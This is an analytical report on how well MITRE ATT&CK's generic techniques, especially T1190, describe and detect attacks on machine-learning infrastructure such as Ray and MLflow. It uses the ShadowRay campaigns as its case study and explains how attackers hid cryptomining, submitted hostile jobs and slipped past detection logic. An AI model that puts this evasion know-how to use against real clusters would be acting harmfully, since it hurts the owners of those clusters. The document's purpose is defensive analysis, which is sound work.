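# Whether generic ATT&amp;CK techniques adequately describe attacks on machine-learning workflows

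## What are ATT&amp;CK, ATLAS and the machine-learning systems being attacked?

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer networks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, built the first version in 2013 for its own exercises, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015 with 96 techniques. By the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part covering business networks and cloud services had grown to 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Security teams use these entries to label incidents, compare products and identify which behaviour they cannot detect.

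Machine-learning systems fit awkwardly into this catalogue. A company that trains its own models usually runs services that accept code from staff, store model files and answer queries over a network. Attackers have broken into such services. Analysts file most break-ins through an exposed service under one broad technique, "Exploit Public-Facing Application" (T1190). Whether such broad labels give a defender enough detail depends on how MITRE builds an entry and on what the machine-learning services do.

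### From tactic to procedure

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines the four levels of ATT&CK. A tactic is the attacker's goal, a technique is a general way of reaching it, a sub-technique is a more specific way, and a procedure is one observed use of a technique or sub-technique.

An ordinary ransomware case shows the levels at work. In August 2021 unidentified attackers got into a company's network, probably through a phishing email, and five days later encrypted most of its machines. The DFIR Report's *CONTInuing the Bazar Ransomware Story* (2021) reconstructs the days between. The attackers were exploring the network within two hours. They copied files out, looked over the backup server on the second day, returned for more files on the fourth and launched the Conti ransomware on the fifth. MITRE later entered the intrusion in the catalogue as MITRE's *C0015* (2022).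 The theft of the files runs down the four levels like this:

- Tactic: Exfiltration, which means getting data out of the network.
- Technique: Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567).
- Sub-technique: Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002).
- Procedure: the attackers used Rclone, a legitimate file-copying tool, to send the contents of shared folders to an account at the storage service MEGA.

One procedure can belong to several techniques. The attackers took the files from shared drives and capped the transfer speed, so MITRE also lists Data from Network Shared Drive (T1039) and Data Transfer Size Limits (T1030) for the same operation. Each sub-technique has exactly one parent technique. Techniques and sub-techniques also have mitigations, which are classes of control, such as network segmentation, rather than specific products.

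Matching an incident to ATT&CK techniques takes judgement. On the last day of the intrusion, the attackers used a tool called Process Hacker on LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials in memory. The DFIR Report says at the start that they dumped the credentials, but later that they "attempted" to. MITRE's page for the intrusion mentions Process Hacker as a tool the attackers had obtained, and lists no credential-dumping technique. The page gives no reason, but it may be because Strom and colleagues warn analysts not to assume a technique that a report doesn't clearly establish. A page can therefore leave out part of an attack for reasons unrelated to how fine-grained the techniques are.

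### Detection strategies and analytics

In October 2018, MITRE added a detection field to ATT&CK techniques. It held a paragraph of general advice on which records to collect and what to look for in them. In October 2025, version 18 replaced that paragraph with a chain of linked entries (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

According to MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX*, each technique or sub-technique has its own detection strategy, which links to analytics, typically one to three. Each analytic contains the logic for one platform, such as Windows or Linux, and lists its log sources. A log source specifies the kind of event the analytic needs (a "data component", such as process creation), the log that records such events and the channel within that log.

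For example, MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025) is the detection strategy for the behaviour in the LSASS attempt. Its analytic looks for an unusual process requesting full access to LSASS, followed by a memory dump, a new file or a change to the Windows registry. The log sources include three numbered event types from Sysmon, Microsoft's monitoring tool, covering access to a process, the start of a process and the creation of a file. A defender can turn this into a working rule in an afternoon, whereas the old paragraphs left most of that work to the reader.

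The new format ties detection closely to the way MITRE divides up behaviour. Version 18 had 691 detection strategies for business networks, the same as its number of entries (216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques). The counts no longer match exactly, as the October 2026 version has 703 strategies for 706 entries, but a broad technique still gets one strategy, and a behaviour without an entry gets none.

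ATT&CK organizes the analytics within a detection strategy by platform. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the platforms as operating systems, network devices, containers, several kinds of cloud service and mobile devices, and none is specific to machine learning. A training cluster therefore appears in ATT&CK as a set of Linux machines or containers. An analytic about training jobs is still possible, because a machine-learning service's own log could fall under the existing data component Application Log Content. But someone would have to write that analytic and attach it to a technique.

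### ATLAS and the machine-learning workflow

MITRE also keeps a companion catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which covers attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, it is arranged into tactics and techniques, and its identifiers begin with AML. Some of the attacks it covers, such as poisoning a model's training data, have no counterpart in ordinary intrusions. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning operations, uses ATLAS to sort attacks by workflow phase. The two catalogues now overlap somewhat, since the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that concern AI. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense also has a project in this area, and Cunningham (2026), who manages research at the Center, lists more threat content and faster incident reporting among the project's aims.

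The workflow itself is easiest to follow through a single model. Suppose a retailer wants one that flags fraudulent orders.

A data scientist, or a scheduled pipeline acting for the team, first submits a job to Ray, open-source software that spreads Python programs over many machines. The job consists of a command to run and a list of the packages and settings it needs. Ray's head node, which coordinates the cluster, accepts the request over the network and starts the program, which then distributes work to the other machines. Ray is designed to run other people's code, and at this step it does so on every machine that takes part. Ray records the job's command, status, times and printed output. The operating system can log each new process, and a proxy in front of the cluster can log the request. These records don't reliably identify who sent the job unless the retailer has put a login in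 front of Ray and keeps the login records.

While the program trains the model, it sends the run's settings and scores to MLflow, an open-source service for tracking experiments, which stores them. When the team is satisfied, an engineer or an automated pipeline registers the model in MLflow's model registry, say as version 7 of "order-fraud", and marks it as the version in use. The training code runs on Ray's machines, while MLflow only writes records. Its database shows that version 7 exists and when it appeared, and the web server's access log can show which address made the request. MLflow also attaches a user name to each run, but by default the training program supplies that name, so it is weak evidence of who acted.

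A registry entry is little more than a name, a number and a path to a checkpoint, the file that holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The checkpoint is usually on a shared disk or in a cloud storage bucket. The training program writes it under a service account, and the storage service runs none of the retailer's code when it accepts the file. The storage access log is useful here because it shows which account read or replaced which file, but the large cloud providers generally leave this detailed logging off until a customer turns it on. Without it, a company can have excellent records of its training jobs and still be unable to tell who has copied its models.

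Finally, a deployment pipeline starts a serving process, which looks up the current version of "order-fraud", fetches and loads the checkpoint, and answers queries from the retailer's shop through a serving API. The serving process runs its own code and sometimes code that comes with the model. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file, while others, such as safetensors, hold only the numbers and their labels. The serving software's log can show which version it loaded and which queries arrived. If a harmful file starts another process on the machine, process logs are more likely to show it.

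### Software bugs and designed functions

An attacker may be able to run code on the retailer's cluster without exploiting a flaw in Ray. If they can reach the head node and no authentication is required, they can submit a job, and Ray is designed to run the jobs it receives. By contrast, a request that makes MLflow return a file from outside its storage area exploits a flaw, and a patched version of MLflow would refuse it.

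MITRE has long used this distinction to decide where a behaviour belongs. Strom and colleagues give two examples. In SQL injection, an attacker submits database commands through a badly written web form. This exploits a flaw, and they place it inside Exploit Public-Facing Application, a technique they say "depends on vulnerable software". In process injection, an attacker loads code into a running program. This relies on a facility that legitimate software also uses, and it has its own entry. On this reasoning, a hostile job on Ray looks more like process injection than SQL injection.

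Many cases are harder to classify. If a service ships without a login because its developers expect customers to keep it on a private network, it works as designed, but its default is unsafe, and people disagree about whether to call that a vulnerability. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes ShadowRay, a series of break-ins at exposed Ray clusters, as a vulnerability and attributes the break-ins to insufficient authentication. The same survey cites work by IBM's X-Force team on commercial platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI, where an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data or steal models even though the login works correctly.

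The difference matters to defenders because they can patch a bug, once a patch is available, and attempts to exploit it often leave odd requests and error messages behind. When an attacker misuses a designed function, there is nothing to patch, and the misuse produces the same records as normal use. Defenders have to detect it from context, such as a job from an unfamiliar address or a night-time download of a checkpoint by an account that has no reason to read it.

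### Three tests for an entry

An entry can be adequate in at least three senses, and it helps to test them separately. It passes the description test if it identifies what the attacker did, the detection test if its analytics would detect it, and the control test if its mitigations include something that would have stopped the attack.

An entry can easily pass the first test and fail the second. ATT&CK's Valid Accounts technique exactly describes an intruder using a stolen password, but employees also log in every day, and Strom and colleagues concede that the use of an account would rarely justify an alert without further context. They expect the control test to be hard for process injection because blocking it outright would break useful software, although defenders can describe it and, with the right monitoring, detect it.

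An inaccurate description can also lead to a useful defence. If an analyst files a hostile Ray job under a technique meant for software bugs, the description is wrong because there was no bug. But if the entry lists keeping the service off the public internet as a mitigation, that control would still have worked, because an attacker who cannot reach the service can neither exploit its flaws nor misuse its functions. Similarly, a rule that detects cryptocurrency-mining software on a cluster would catch some intruders without showing how they got in.

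The *Blog Posts* page of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense summarises a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows, which concluded that a rule's ATT&CK label does not show how deep or good the detection is. A companion study, on the intrusion group Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage of techniques can hide weak detection. A machine-learning team could make the same mistake by counting T1190 as covered because it has a rule with that label.

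### The case for broad entries and the case for narrow ones

Those who would keep the techniques broad argue that a label is useful when it means the same thing in a hospital and a bank, and still does in five years, when the retailer may well have replaced Ray with something else. Similarly, Strom and colleagues pitch ATT&CK at a middle level because individual exploits and malware samples are too numerous to plan a defence around. MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 partly to bring the number of techniques back to a manageable level. Supporters of broad techniques would therefore put the details of a Ray cluster in the procedure examples, where readers can find them.

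That last step is a problem because procedure examples have no detection strategies or mitigations of their own. MITRE attaches both to techniques and sub-techniques. A defender who looks up an attack on a training cluster and finds only a broad entry gets analytics that may point to web server logs when the evidence is in the scheduler's records. Advocates of workflow-specific entries want the catalogue to direct that defender to the job record, the registry or the storage log. They can also partly answer the worry about stability, since an entry for submitting a job to a scheduler need not mention Ray and would apply equally to its successors. A short catalogue also has drawbacks. In a blog post from before sub-techniques existed, the security company Tripwire granted that strict curation keeps ATT&CK from growing unwieldy but warned that it may leave critical gaps.

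MITRE has precedents for both splitting a broad category and keeping it whole. ATT&amp;CK once treated gathering data and sending it out as a single tactic, and MITRE split them partly because defenders can detect the two in different places. MITRE kept SQL injection within T1190 because the variants differ little in how attackers carry them out and how defenders detect or prevent them. Both decisions depended largely on whether the defender's work changes. T1190 is therefore enough if hostile jobs, altered artifacts and copied checkpoints show up in the same logs as any other attack on an exposed server and the same controls work against them. Otherwise, MITRE's reasoning supports dividing it.

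## What does "Exploit Public-Facing Application" cover, and how is it meant to be detected?

T1190 is ATT&CK's entry for getting into a network by exploiting a weakness in an internet-facing system. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) lists software bugs, temporary glitches and misconfigurations as possible weaknesses. MITRE last revised the entry in May 2026, so the October release did not change this definition.

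Most of the targets in T1190 are websites and web servers, but the entry also covers databases, file-sharing and remote-login services, protocols for managing routers, and "any other system with Internet-accessible open sockets", meaning anything that accepts connections from the internet. The technique has no sub-techniques and applies to seven platforms: Windows, Linux, macOS, containers, network devices, rented cloud infrastructure and ESXi, which is VMware's software for running virtual machines.

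The procedure examples come from more than 70 groups, campaigns and tools, and some have little in common. The group APT39 got into networks through SQL injection. In the Cutting Edge campaign, attackers bypassed the login on Ivanti's VPN appliances and injected commands. When customers applied temporary fixes, the attackers used another flaw to get around them. In the 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, intruders sent crafted requests to one page, combining a login bypass with a flaw that let them run code. MITRE also lists ShadowRay under this technique, as exploitation of a numbered vulnerability in exposed Ray servers.

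Nearly all the examples involve bugs, and only two mention a misconfiguration. The group BackdoorDiplomacy exploited misconfigured servers running Plesk, a web-hosting control panel, and the group TeamPCP exploited misconfigurations in GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software. An older definition, preserved in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application Mappings*, listed "a design vulnerability" instead of misconfiguration and required the attacker to cause unintended behaviour. The current definition doesn't have that requirement, so it can cover a service that works exactly as its developers intended but that somebody has wrongly put on the internet. The technique therefore no longer depends on vulnerable software, as it did in Strom and colleagues' description, but its detection logic has changed less.

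### The chain of evidence in DET0080

In MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2025), the detection strategy for T1190 (DET0080) combines up to four kinds of evidence, each of which means little alone. Suppose an intruder attacks the retailer's online shop through a flaw in its search form.

The chain starts with an unusual request, which the web server records in its access log. MITRE suggests suspicious patterns to look for, such as database keywords in place of a search term, character sequences for reaching files outside the intended folder, and the markers of serialized Java objects (objects packed into bytes for transport).

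The next sign is a burst of errors. A web server answers every request with a status code. Codes in the 400s mean that it rejected the request, and codes in the 500s mean that the server itself failed. An intruder probing for a flaw tends to produce a burst of both. MITRE's corresponding entry for industrial systems, which Y-Security's *DET0740 Detection of Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2025) reproduces, explains that exploits sometimes fail, make the program unstable or crash it. On Linux, blocks by a web application firewall, which filters out hostile requests before they reach the site, are also a sign.

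If an attempt succeeds, the shop's web server process starts a program it normally wouldn't, such as a shell (a program that takes typed commands) or a download tool. An intruder would use these to run commands and fetch more software. On Linux, the intruder may instead write a web shell, a file on the site that accepts commands through a browser.

Finally, the server connects out to a machine the intruder controls. MITRE marks this link as optional in the Windows analytic.

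A defender sets a time window for the events to occur in. In the Windows analytic, the suggested window is 15 minutes and the suggested error threshold is more than five in five minutes. Automated scanners send odd requests to every public website all day, and broken links produce errors, so a rule based on either alone would give the retailer's security team too many alerts. An odd request followed by a burst of errors and then a shell is much rarer.

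### The Linux, container and cloud analytics

DET0080 has seven analytics, one per platform. The three for Linux, containers and rented cloud infrastructure matter most for machine-learning services, which usually run on those platforms.

| Analytic | Sequence of events | Log sources | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN0220 (Linux) | Suspicious requests; a spike in server errors or firewall blocks; the web server or an interpreter starts a shell or download tool, or writes a web shell; an outbound connection | Apache or nginx access logs; the Linux audit log's record of each program start; the contents of web traffic | Server processes to watch; tools they should not start; rate of errors or requests; time window |
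| AN0222 (containers) | A suspicious request; a shell, a command or an added container; a connection to the internet or the metadata service | Logs of the cluster's gateway for outside traffic, including spikes in server errors; Docker and Kubernetes records of commands run in containers, or unexpected child processes; traffic leaving the containers | Parts of the cluster that face the internet; metadata addresses; time window |
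| AN0223 (cloud) | Exploit-like input or a spike in errors at the load balancer; the workload starts a shell or contacts the metadata service; a connection to new outside machines | The load balancer's web logs; records of network flows | Accounts, subscriptions and regions to include; error threshold |

The metadata service is an internal address where a cloud machine can look up information about itself, often including temporary credentials. An intruder who gets those credentials may be able to act as the machine elsewhere in the company's cloud account.

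The log sources don't always cover every step in the sequence. AN0223 includes a workload starting a shell, but neither of its log sources records processes, so a defender who collects only those logs would see the network traffic and miss the shell. AN0220 has process records, but its only network source covers hostile content in web requests, so a defender would need another source to see the outbound connection.

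AN0220's description includes Python among the programs that might act as the server, but its sample settings leave Python off the list of servers to watch and put it on the list of tools that a server shouldn't start. That's harmless for a shop written in PHP. For a service written in Python, which routinely starts other Python processes, a defender would have to edit both lists first. MITRE makes the lists adjustable for this sort of reason, so the mismatch isn't an error in the analytic. However, only the Windows analytic has a setting for child processes that the defender knows to be legitimate.

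Security vendors often write much narrower rules but still file them under the broad technique. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, has at least four rules for flaws in TeamCity, a server for building software, and files them all under T1190. A product-specific rule can match the exact request that a known exploit sends, which the generic analytic can't do, but the rule goes out of date as the product changes.

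### Which web attacks fit the logic

The full detection chain works best when the hostile request looks abnormal, exploitation causes errors, and the server does not normally start shells. Many ordinary attacks at least roughly meet these conditions.

Attacks on Log4j, a logging component in many Java programs, fit this detection approach almost perfectly. The intruder sends text that rarely appears in normal requests, and the vulnerable server fetches and runs the intruder's code. MITRE's list of suspicious patterns includes several forms of that text. Command injection, in which the intruder inserts an operating-system command into a form field, fits nearly as well because it often needs a shell to work.

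SQL injection, the textbook case of T1190, fits less well than one might expect. The request usually looks odd, and clumsy attempts cause database errors. But an intruder who only wants the customer table can read it through the database without starting a shell. The attack may not cause errors either. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that Microsoft's threat protection for Azure databases may alert on faulty SQL statements but may miss valid ones used maliciously.

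Some of the attacks MITRE lists as examples need no shell. The group menuPass, for instance, exploited flaws in Pulse Secure's VPN software to hijack the sessions of people who had already logged in. The intruder then looks like an employee working from home, and the server need not start any new program.

Of the three conditions, errors are the easiest for a careful attacker to avoid, because the attacker can install a copy of a popular product and practise until the exploit works first time. Avoiding a shell is harder. ManageEngine's *What is exploitation of public-facing applications?*, a vendor's guide to its own monitoring product, calls a web server starting a command interpreter the most reliable sign of T1190. This is sound advice for an online shop but poor advice for a server whose job is to start other programs. MITRE allows for this on Windows, where it gives a Microsoft tool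 for building software as an example of a legitimate child process.

MITRE doesn't say how many links in the chain should trigger an alert, so the effect of a broken link depends on how many the defender requires. A team that requires all of them will have few false alarms but will miss menuPass. A team that alerts on the shell alone will catch the quiet exploit, but it will also flag every legitimate job that opens a shell on a build server.

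### Mitigations and the controls that follow from them

T1190 has eight mitigations:

- Application Isolation and Sandboxing, to limit what else a compromised program can reach.
- Exploit Protection, here a web application firewall.
- Filter Network Traffic, to stop public servers from connecting out to an attacker's machines.
- Limit Access to Resource Over Network, to take services off the internet if only staff need them.
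- Network Segmentation, to keep public servers apart from the rest of the network.
- Privileged Account Management, to give service accounts only the permissions they need.
- Update Software.
- Vulnerability Scanning.

Updating software is meant to fix flaws, and a web application firewall is meant to block requests it can recognise as hostile. The controls on isolation, outbound traffic, segmentation and permissions limit the damage however the intruder got in, and taking an internal service off the internet helps whether or not the service has a bug. None of the eight mitigations mentions requiring a login, which is odd because the entry covers misconfigurations, and a missing login is one of the most obvious a public service can have.

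Mitigations are advice, but a company often needs something an auditor can check. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's website, Mappings Explorer, links ATT&CK techniques to the requirements in security standards. *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK* (Bergeron and Bah, 2026) describes how the Center did this for the Cloud Controls Matrix, a standard from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance. Analysts compared each control in the standard with ATT&CK's mitigations and techniques, then linked it to the techniques it would help against. They found more than 200 relevant controls and made over 900 links.

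The retailer can read the links in the other direction. If it looks up T1190, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application* gives the relevant controls with the analysts' reasons. Three of them show how general advice becomes a requirement:

| Control | What it requires | Closest ATT&CK mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| I&S-06, Segmentation and Segregation | Separate the cloud environment at the level of the virtual network, the subnet and the application | Network Segmentation |
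| TVM-06, External Library Vulnerabilities | Keep an inventory of third-party code, check it against vulnerability databases and automate patching | Update Software |
| AIS-05, Automated Application Security Testing | Test applications for injection attacks and session hijacking, from development through to production | Vulnerability Scanning |

The links are useful because an auditor can ask to see a library inventory or a test report. But they attach to T1190 as a whole, so every attack under that label gets the same list of controls. If the retailer tests its shop for SQL injection, it can record progress against T1190 while its training cluster stays open to the internet. The controls are also broad, and Bergeron and Bah say that AIS-05 can mitigate up to 20 techniques and sub-techniques. The mapping uses version 17.1 of ATT&CK, which predates MITRE's detection strategies, so it connects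 controls to techniques but not to analytics.

The Center is more exact when it assesses individual products. It caps Amazon's vulnerability scanner at a partial score for T1190 because the scanner doesn't help against unknown flaws or software it can't analyse. It also credits Google's Identity-Aware Proxy, which lets a request through to an application only if the user has the right role. This control fills the gap over logins in MITRE's own list, but a defender has to look beyond that list to find it.

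### When the service is not on the internet

"Public-facing" refers to where the attacker is, and exploiting the same flaw from somewhere else can fall under a different technique. Suppose the retailer's MLflow server is reachable only from the office network, and an intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop uses it to exploit the server. T1190 no longer applies, even though the request and the bug are the same as in an attack from outside.

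ATT&CK's technique for this case is Exploitation of Remote Services (T1210). MITRE's *Exploitation of Remote Services* defines it as exploiting a service "once inside of a network", commonly to move from one machine to another. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1210 Exploitation of Remote Services Mappings* says the targets include databases and web servers on internal networks.

Defending against T1210 is much like defending against Exploit Public-Facing Application. MITRE's mitigations again include segmentation, limited permissions, updates and scanning, but the scanning covers the internal network. The Windows analytic in MITRE's *Exploitation of Remote Services* (2025) combines an incoming connection with a crash or abnormal restart, a suspicious child process and signs of movement to other machines. It therefore depends on much the same conditions as DET0080: the exploit disturbs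 the service, and the service doesn't normally start the programs the intruder starts.

A larger difference is that T1210 covers only programming errors, while T1190 also covers misconfigurations. An internal service that works properly but has no login therefore falls outside T1210's definition.

Services without a login are hard to classify even when they are exposed to the internet. External Remote Services (T1133) mainly covers remote access from outside, such as VPNs. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1133 External Remote Services* reproduces text that also includes exposed services that need no authentication, such as the control interfaces of Docker and Kubernetes. An analyst could reasonably file an open cluster under T1133 for its missing login or under T1190 for its misconfiguration. The choice matters because the Center links T1133 to a control on strong authentication,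 while T1190 leads first to patches, firewalls and DET0080.

Microsoft's guidance on Kubernetes maps its *Exposed sensitive interfaces* technique to T1133 (External Remote Services). The technique covers management tools that need no login by default, such as Kubeflow, a platform for machine-learning workflows. It also covers interfaces that are open only within a cluster, which stretches the meaning of "external" considerably.

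The remaining candidate is Remote Services (T1021), which covers an intruder who logs in to a service such as remote desktop. The first analytic in MITRE's *Behavioral Detection Strategy for Remote Service Logins and Post-Access Activity* (2025) detects a user account logging on, followed by unusual commands, file changes or connections. A service with no login produces no logon event. So if an intruder on the office network uses an internal service that requires no password, an analyst has to apply one of these four techniques beyond its definition to record it.

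## Do generic techniques describe hostile job submission on Ray?

For most of Ray's history, anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could run code on it without a password or an exploit. This makes attacks on Ray hard to describe with techniques that assume an attacker uses a password or exploits a bug. Attackers have been submitting jobs to other people's clusters since at least September 2023. MITRE has recorded the attacks in both ATT&CK and ATLAS, so readers can compare the labels its analysts chose with what happened.

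### How Ray accepts and runs a job

The head node of a Ray cluster serves a dashboard, a web page where staff can monitor the machines and jobs. The Jobs API, which programs use to submit work, runs on the same network port. Anyone with access to the dashboard can read a job's output, including its error messages.

A job's command doesn't have to involve machine learning. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild*, Ray also runs ordinary shell commands. A Python job can also use Ray's functions to list the machines in the cluster and their processor counts, then run work on any of them. The retailer's fraud model trains this way, and a hostile program can use the same functions.

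Anyscale, which maintains Ray, left it to customers to keep strangers out. Its documentation states that security and isolation "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", for example with a firewall. Many customers left their clusters open. Oligo Security found that deployment templates on GitHub and Ray's own Kubernetes guide made the dashboard listen on every network interface, which can expose it to the internet. The industry experts Oligo spoke to did not know that the dashboard had a Jobs API.

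### Why Anyscale disputes CVE-2023-48022

In late 2023, three groups of outside researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. The fifth was the missing authorization in the Jobs API, listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public register of vulnerabilities. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and records Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant to run outside a strictly controlled network. The register marks the entry as disputed, meaning its operators take no side.

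Anyscale's argument is reasonable, since Ray is meant to run submitted code. The company agreed that Ray should have authorization eventually but put it off because the change was complex and might break existing systems.

Oligo objects that many scanners skip disputed entries, so a customer can get a clean scan of a cluster that is still open to anyone. At the time, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list the problem.

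The dispute matters more for controls than for the ATT&CK label. T1190 covers misconfigurations as well as vulnerabilities, so it can apply either way, but a company that relied on patches would have waited two years for Ray to offer a login.

### ShadowRay and ShadowRay 2.0

Oligo Security named the vulnerability ShadowRay, and MITRE also uses the name for the first campaign. Oligo found thousands of compromised servers in hundreds of clusters. The oldest trace was a reverse shell from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the advisory appeared. In a reverse shell, the victim's machine connects out to the attacker, who can then type commands on it. An attack before the advisory is less surprising for a designed function than for a bug, since an attacker could have learned about the function from Ray's documentation.

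Most of the clusters that Oligo reported had reverse shells or cryptocurrency miners on them. They also held database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Job histories show that attackers read the machines' password hashes several times, but for most of the other data, Oligo shows only that attackers could have taken it.

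Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost $1 billion. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an estimate of what the hijacking cost users. Oligo's evidence probably doesn't support a cost nearly that large, because a miner that uses an expensive machine for a few weeks does not cost the owner the price of the machine.

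*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second, more elaborate campaign that may have begun in September 2024 and that Oligo identified in early November 2025. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. These servers were exposed but not necessarily compromised, and some were decoys set up by researchers.

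The attackers first sent small test jobs to many addresses. Each job made the server contact a machine the attackers were monitoring, so they could see which clusters would run their code. They then submitted a larger job that listed every working machine in the cluster and used Ray's scheduler to run malware on each one. Another job counted the processors and claimed about 60% of them for mining, leaving enough for the owner's work to make the theft harder to notice. The attackers also used compromised clusters to search for more clusters to attack.

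Lumelsky and Elbaz found one affected cluster with more than a thousand machines. They also report that the attackers stole database credentials, and that one server gave access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but they had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub removed their new account a week later, they opened another within two hours.

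Even Oligo's researchers find it hard to say what kind of weakness this is. They call it a flaw throughout, but they also write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed" to get in.

### Three mappings of the attacks

ATT&CK's campaign entry for the first set of attacks, C0045, is MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024). It lists ten techniques and sub-techniques:

- Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190): using CVE-2023-48022 on exposed Ray servers.
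- Python (T1059.006): opening reverse shells with a Python module.
- Unix Shell Configuration Modification (T1546.004): running commands in interactive and reverse shells.
- Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068): downloading a program to gain full control of a machine.
- Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105): downloading the XMRig miner.
- Encrypted/Encoded File (T1027.013): disguising Python code by encoding it.
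- Tool (T1588.002): obtaining XMRig and Interactsh, a service that reports when a target makes contact.
- /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow (T1003.008): reading password hashes.
- Compute Hijacking (T1496.001): mining on the clusters' graphics processors.
- System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016): making the machines send queries that revealed their addresses.

Apart from its references to Ray and graphics processors, the page could be describing an attack on almost any Linux server. None of the ten techniques mentions job submission, and the text does not mention the Jobs API. A defender who reads only this page will therefore not learn that Ray's own job history may be the best record of the attack. MITRE could have described the jobs in the procedure text under T1190, so the technique's breadth did not cause the omission.

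Another label, Unix Shell Configuration Modification, fits loosely. It covers changes to the files a shell reads when it starts, whereas MITRE's example describes only running commands. The attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 did change such a file, but MITRE last edited C0045 in December 2024, before Oligo found that campaign.

C0045 also has no technique from Exfiltration or from Collection, the tactic for gathering data, although MITRE writes under T1190 that the attackers exposed sensitive data. This gap has a different cause from the missing job submission, because ATT&CK has many techniques for stealing data and MITRE's analysts could have added one. They may have decided that Oligo had shown exposure rather than theft, which would fit MITRE's advice not to assume a technique that a report does not establish.

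MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020) describes the attack in case study AML.CS0023, whose seven steps include collecting and exfiltrating AI artifacts. Much of the wording is conditional, such as that adversaries "could collect AI artifacts". In one step, the attacker uses a stolen Hugging Face token to replace the victim's models, which Oligo describes as a possibility but does not report seeing. The case study therefore gives a fuller account of what the access made possible than C0045, which keeps closer to what the attackers did.

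A third mapping, from the cloud network security company Aviatrix, lists eight ATT&CK techniques. It should be used with care because it dates ShadowRay 2.0 to early 2024, confusing the two campaigns. It also names only Ray 2.8.0 and earlier as affected by CVE-2023-48022, whereas Lumelsky and Elbaz report attacks on later, fully updated versions.

| Part of the attack | C0045 | AML.CS0023 | Vendor mapping |
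|---|---|---|---|
| Finding clusters | None | Active Scanning | None |
| Getting in | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| Running code | Python | None | None |
| Taking credentials | /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow | Unsecured Credentials | None |
| Collecting data | None | AI Artifact Collection | None |
| Sending data out | None | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |
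| Using the machines | Compute Hijacking | Financial Harm | Resource Hijacking |

Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) is the only technique that all three share, though they also record, under different names, that the attackers profited from the victims' computing power. The overlap on T1190 is weak support for that technique, because both MITRE entries rely on Oligo's research and ATLAS borrowed the technique from ATT&CK. The ATLAS case study does explain under this technique that anyone with network access can use the Jobs API to run code. But it has no separate step for running that code, so the job appears only as a detail of how the attacker got in.

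T1190 is a reasonably good description of how the attackers reached the cluster but a poor description of what they did there.

### DET0080 and a valid hostile job

T1190's detection strategy, DET0080, looks for an odd request, a burst of errors, an unexpected program and an outbound connection. The following assessment of how it would perform against a hostile Ray job is based on its published logic and Oligo's account of the attacks, not on a test. Suppose a stranger finds the retailer's cluster and submits a job that downloads and starts a cryptocurrency miner.

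The request goes to the normal address in the normal format. The command is in the request body, which web access logs usually leave out. The retailer could inspect the full traffic contents, as the Linux analytic suggests, but every legitimate job request contains a command too.

The attack may also produce no web errors, because the server returns a success code when Ray accepts a valid job. If the command fails later, the error message goes into the job's output. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers read these messages on compromised dashboards and corrected their programs until they worked. This trial and error appeared in Ray's job logs rather than in the web logs that DET0080 uses to detect it.

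The unexpected program is the biggest problem. Once the retailer adds Python to the list of servers that the Linux analytic watches, the rule will trigger whenever Ray starts a Python program or a shell, which is how Ray runs legitimate jobs.

The outbound connection is more useful, but training jobs also connect out to fetch packages and data. The attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 downloaded their malware from GitLab and GitHub, where many companies keep their own code. They also encrypted the mining traffic and sent it over the port that secure websites use.

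A team that alerts only on the full chain would therefore probably miss this job, but alerting on a shell alone would flag much of the cluster's normal work.

Supporters of the generic technique have two good replies. The first is that MITRE expects users to tune the lists. The retailer could record which programs its jobs normally start, then look for any others. This should work well if the cluster runs the same few pipelines every night. It will work less well for a research group whose staff run new code every day. In either case, removing Python and shells from the list also removes the sign that makes DET0080 effective on an ordinary web server.

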